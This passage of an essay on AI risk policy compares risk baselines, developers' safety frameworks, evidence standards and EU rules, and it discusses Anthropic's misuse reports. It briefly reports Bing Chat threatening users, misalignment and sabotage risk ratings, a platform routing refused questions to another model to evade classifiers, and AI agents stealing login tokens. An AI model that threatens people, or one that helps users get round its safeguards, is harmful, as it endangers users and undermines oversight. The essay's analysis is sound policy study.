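times its original level, an increase of 63%. With a pre-AI baseline and the same limit, the second model would already fail, because the total increase would be 10.25%. Smaller steps don't solve the problem: twenty releases that each add 2.5% raise the risk by 64%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up.

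A pre-AI baseline also has a drawback. Once the models on the market together exceed the risk limit, every new model of similar ability is judged to exceed it too, even one that gives attackers nothing they don't already have. This baseline is the right one for measuring how much the danger has grown, but it is a poor guide to whether withholding one more model would help, and developers need to know both. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

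A company with a closed model can lower the baseline for everyone by strengthening its safeguards or withdrawing the model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so any risk it adds stays in the baseline. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers of open models set the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively than developers of closed ones. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself.

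### Competitors' models as the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues at GovAI found that at least six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models as a baseline.

The clauses varied. Microsoft measured what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security levels if public models with weaker security had similar abilities. OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if another company released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. It also promised to remain more protective than the other company. Anthropic said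 it might lower its safeguards in such a case because it would add little to the risk, and that it would then press the US government to regulate.

Meta's version was the most permissive on paper. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe scenario wouldn't occur without that model. Under a literal reading, two equally capable models could both stay below the threshold, because an attacker without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in liability law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

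The companies' reasoning makes sense only in a narrow case. Strict safeguards on one model may achieve little if a terrorist knows about another model that offers the same help, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. A less capable but famous model may attract attackers who have never heard of the most dangerous one, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

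The reasoning fails for many accidents. A chatbot that gives bad health advice harms its own users, so a second such chatbot harms more people. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Together, they carry roughly twice the risk of one.

Such a clause is also hard to apply honestly, because a company has to know what a competitor's model can do and how good its safeguards are, and competitors don't publish everything. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

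Even with perfect information, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

### Anthropic's two kinds of rating

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its clause about competitors with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. The old policy had committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, although the clause allowed an exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer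 would lose its ability to do safety research.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must then also describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the small-share argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

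This makes a baseline argument harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if competitors did less. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has also dropped its implied promise to pause when it can't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund think these changes make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they prefer them to a promise the company wouldn't keep, partly because the old exception gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't.

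Anthropic's policy uses more than one baseline. Its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". That is a pre-AI baseline in Alaga and Chen's sense, so other companies' releases can't make a model look less capable. Anthropic considers competitors later, when it decides how to respond to the model's capabilities.

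The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and defined both measures. Marginal risk was what Anthropic's systems added to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk was what the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. That second definition is a little misleading, because the real total would be higher if competitors were less careful. The summary gave one overall rating for each threat:

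| Threat | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Given these ratings, Anthropic didn't need to argue that its share of a high risk was small. However, METR found in an outside review that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

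Hacking has no rating of its own. Williams and Freund note that version 3 removed its references to cyber operations without explanation, and suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect them to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepted that hacking may not be catastrophic enough by itself but found its absence from the August report odd. The omission is awkward because the choice of baseline currently makes such a visible difference for hacking.

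### A third developer

Some critics reject marginal reasoning when lives are at stake. If a virus laboratory has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, they argue, finding a second, equally careless laboratory doesn't excuse the first. They add that only three to ten companies are developing the most advanced AI, so each company's share of the total risk should be between a tenth and a third. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, they argue, even a tenth of it is far too much.

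That division works when the risks are small and independent, but it can go badly wrong when they are large. A toy model shows why. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe if it does. The developers are equally likely to get there first, and the first such AI decides the outcome. With *n* developers, the chance of disaster is

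(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Dividing the total by three would assign the third developer about 30 points, roughly ten times what it adds. The first developer adds most of the danger, and disaster is already very likely by the time the third arrives.

But all three developers can make this calculation. Each finds that dropping out alone would reduce the chance of disaster by only 2.88 points, and each may decide to carry on. If they all stopped together, the whole 89.28% chance would disappear. The marginal figure is therefore right for a company deciding alone, but not for a government or an agreement that could stop all three. The toy model also leaves out the possibility that a third competitor makes the other two hurry.

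It also leaves out Anthropic's side of the argument, because it gives every developer the same chance of success. If the third developer had a 50% chance of making its AI safe, its arrival would lower the chance of disaster from 86.4% to about 76%, because it would sometimes finish before a more reckless competitor. Its arrival would lower the risk only if its chance of success were above about 19%, nearly twice that of the others. A company can easily persuade itself that it is above that threshold. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safety measures and underestimate their competitors'.

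## Deciding how much evidence is needed before acting

A company or government that has settled on a baseline still has to decide how sure it must be of an added risk before acting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

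Of the two main standards, the evidence-first one calls for restrictions only once evidence shows a real added risk, while the precautionary one calls for safeguards unless someone can rule out serious harm. They lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but it rarely is. The Active Site trial, for example, left open whether models gave novices modest help in the laboratory or none. That result doesn't justify adding a restriction under the first standard or removing one under the second.

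Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. Their writing group includes Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Stephen Casper, who have taken different sides elsewhere.

### The case for evidence first

In 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued similarly when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying the approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

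This camp cares most about evidence of marginal risk, because it affects where to intervene. If chatbots add little to what a search engine offers, a government may do better to regulate the companies that sell biological materials. While that evidence is gathered, supporters of this standard want governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers publish more about their safety practices, track harms after release and give legal protection to outsiders who test models in good faith. They also accept that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay action.

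In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give another reason not to rely on restricting models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding misuse. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also want to reform institutions rather than protect them from change. For example, they ask how to speed up clinical trials, which become the bottleneck if AI speeds up drug discovery. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't think preserving the status quo should be a goal in itself.

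Making systems more resilient avoids part of the dilemma. Replacing old hospital software, for example, also protects against hackers who don't use AI, so it can be worth the money even if AI turns out to add little risk. But someone still has to pay for it before the evidence is available. Replacing software can also take years, whereas a developer can publish a model's weights in a day.

### Rules that produce evidence

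Casper and colleagues argue that demanding proof before acting can prevent the proof from appearing. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because such documents can make them lose a lawsuit. Companies therefore have good reason not to write the documents that a regulator may be waiting for.

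A safety record can also look reassuring mainly because it is short. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch, by the method used earlier for 30 failed attempts.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta. That is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

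Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules help a government learn more.

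They list 15 such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by both the developer and an independent party, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and that the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI. They consider the downside of registration "practically negligible", since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right, but the downside of independent assessments seems larger, because they cost more and could delay a release if the law required them beforehand.

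The two camps therefore agree on much, including testing, disclosure, incident reporting and access for outside researchers. They mainly disagree about whether to make a developer restrict or withhold a model before the evidence arrives. More disclosure won't settle that, because people can disagree about whether the same test results are bad enough to justify restrictions. It helps to agree beforehand on which result will trigger which response. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help a novice make a virus can still agree on what should happen if one does.

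### When a $50 million safeguard pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how little certainty a safeguard may need. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safeguard costs $50 million and halves the chance *p* of a loss of $100 billion. It pays for itself if

*p* × 0.5 × $100 billion > $50 million, so *p* > 0.1%

A chance *p* of one in a thousand is enough to justify acting, and no uplift trial could show directly that a model created a risk of that size. The threshold depends on how well the safeguard works. If the safeguard reduced the chance by only a tenth, *p* would have to exceed 0.5%.

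The calculation also assumes that whoever pays for the safeguard cares about the whole loss. A developer that expected to bear only 1% of the loss would find the safeguard worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 10%. This is an argument against leaving the decision entirely to developers, whichever standard they use.

The formula depends on *p*, which nobody knows. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wrote of the risk from artificial general intelligence that estimating its probability "is not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. The same problem largely applies to a biological attack aided by AI. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its own staff disagreed about the size of that risk and about whether they could meaningfully estimate it. If plausible values of *p* range from 0.001% to 1%, the expected saving ranges from $500,000 to $500 million.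 That is between a hundredth of the safeguard's cost and ten times its cost, so the formula can support either decision.

One reply is that the decision doesn't require a precise estimate. Someone who gives the 1% estimate a weight of one in ten and the 0.001% estimate a weight of nine in ten gets an average just above 0.1% and should buy the safeguard. However, those weights are also guesses.

A better reply is that one mistake is easier to correct than the other. A company that installs an unnecessary filter can switch it off next year and lose only what the filter has cost so far, but nobody can undo a pandemic. That is a reason to add a safety margin. Counting an irreversible loss at five times its monetary value, for instance, would lower the threshold from 0.1% to 0.02%. The size of the margin is a value judgement, but it needs some limit, because otherwise a sufficiently terrible imagined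 loss would justify any precaution.

Precautions can also be hard to reverse. A law may stay in force after the fear that led to it has passed, and people can die when a restriction delays a vaccine. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for safeguards that are cheap, narrow and easy to remove, and much weaker for a ban on releasing a model.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

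Anthropic applied a precautionary standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It explained that its policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company hadn't yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. Under the second condition, Anthropic had to show that a model was below the threshold by a margin that allowed for error before it could forgo those protections.

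Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 while it was still evaluating whether the model needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The threshold for requiring them was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold to do without them. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out that the model needed the stronger protections.

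The main safeguard was a set of classifiers. These are separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls, mainly to keep people from stealing the model's weights. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

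The precautionary argument is strongest for safeguards like these, which were narrow and reversible. Other companies made similar decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

### METR's review of a "very low" risk

A precautionary standard is strict only if someone carefully checks a developer's claim to have ruled out harm. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people at the company used the model. In a May review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and problems with its framing.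 Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That evidence came after the model's release, so it couldn't have justified the release. Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk without having shown it, and making a habit of this would be dangerous with a more capable model.

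Anthropic had shared unpublished material with METR for the review. Both camps want more outside scrutiny of this kind, and in this case METR found weaknesses in an argument whose conclusion was probably correct.

### Capability in European law

The EU AI Act uses capability to decide which general-purpose models need extra scrutiny. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer's duties can therefore begin before anyone has shown that its model causes harm.

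The definition has a similar weakness to a post-AI baseline. It compares a model with the best ones available, so a model could in principle stop qualifying when better ones appear, even though it can still help an attacker just as much.

The law, though, treats capability as only one part of the risk. According to Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on factors such as the conditions of misuse, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the accompanying Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires them always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must consider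 the model's propensities and what its setting allows it to do, as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP gives offensive hacking as an example of a capability in the Code, and "lawlessness" and misalignment with human intent as examples of propensities.

This division of the work is sensible because capability is easier to test before release than propensity or intent. It is therefore a workable trigger for closer study, and the fuller assessment can then cover the other factors. The Code is also partly precautionary, because developers must keep assessing and reducing risk until every identified risk is acceptable. There is little experience of enforcement so far. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

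### Five biology cases from September 2026

Tests and trials can't show whether anyone is trying to misuse a model. Developers can learn something about that from their own users, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also serve weapons development:

- Researchers sought help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, with the work planned at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests.
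- One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers kept this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, and the classifiers let it through.
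- In two cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The classifiers mostly didn't intervene, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat. The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. The Washington Examiner wrote in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which is more than the evidence supports.

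The cases do show that professional scientists doing sensitive research wanted these models enough to evade Anthropic's regional restrictions. They also show the limits of safeguards on a single model. The platform behind the chikungunya requests sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse, and the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

It is much harder to tell from these cases how much risk Claude adds. Nobody knows how the research would have gone without it, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such work is. In a separate 30-day review of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the institutions and some technical details, which makes its judgements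 hard for outsiders to check.

The 2025 safeguards were also designed to stop people with only basic training, whereas the people in these cases were working scientists, some with access to laboratories and dangerous viruses. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a novice could make a weapon, but better evidence that safeguards designed for novices largely fail to cover scientists like these. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. It has already restricted a wide range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5, and a filter that broad will block more legitimate research than the one on Opus 4 did.

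For hacking, the same publication describes completed crimes. In about 34 hours, one group linked to the ShinyHunters extortion collective took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 corporate accounts, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A policymaker who wants evidence of harm before acting doesn't have to wait for a first victim, but would still want to know how much the criminals could have done without Claude.
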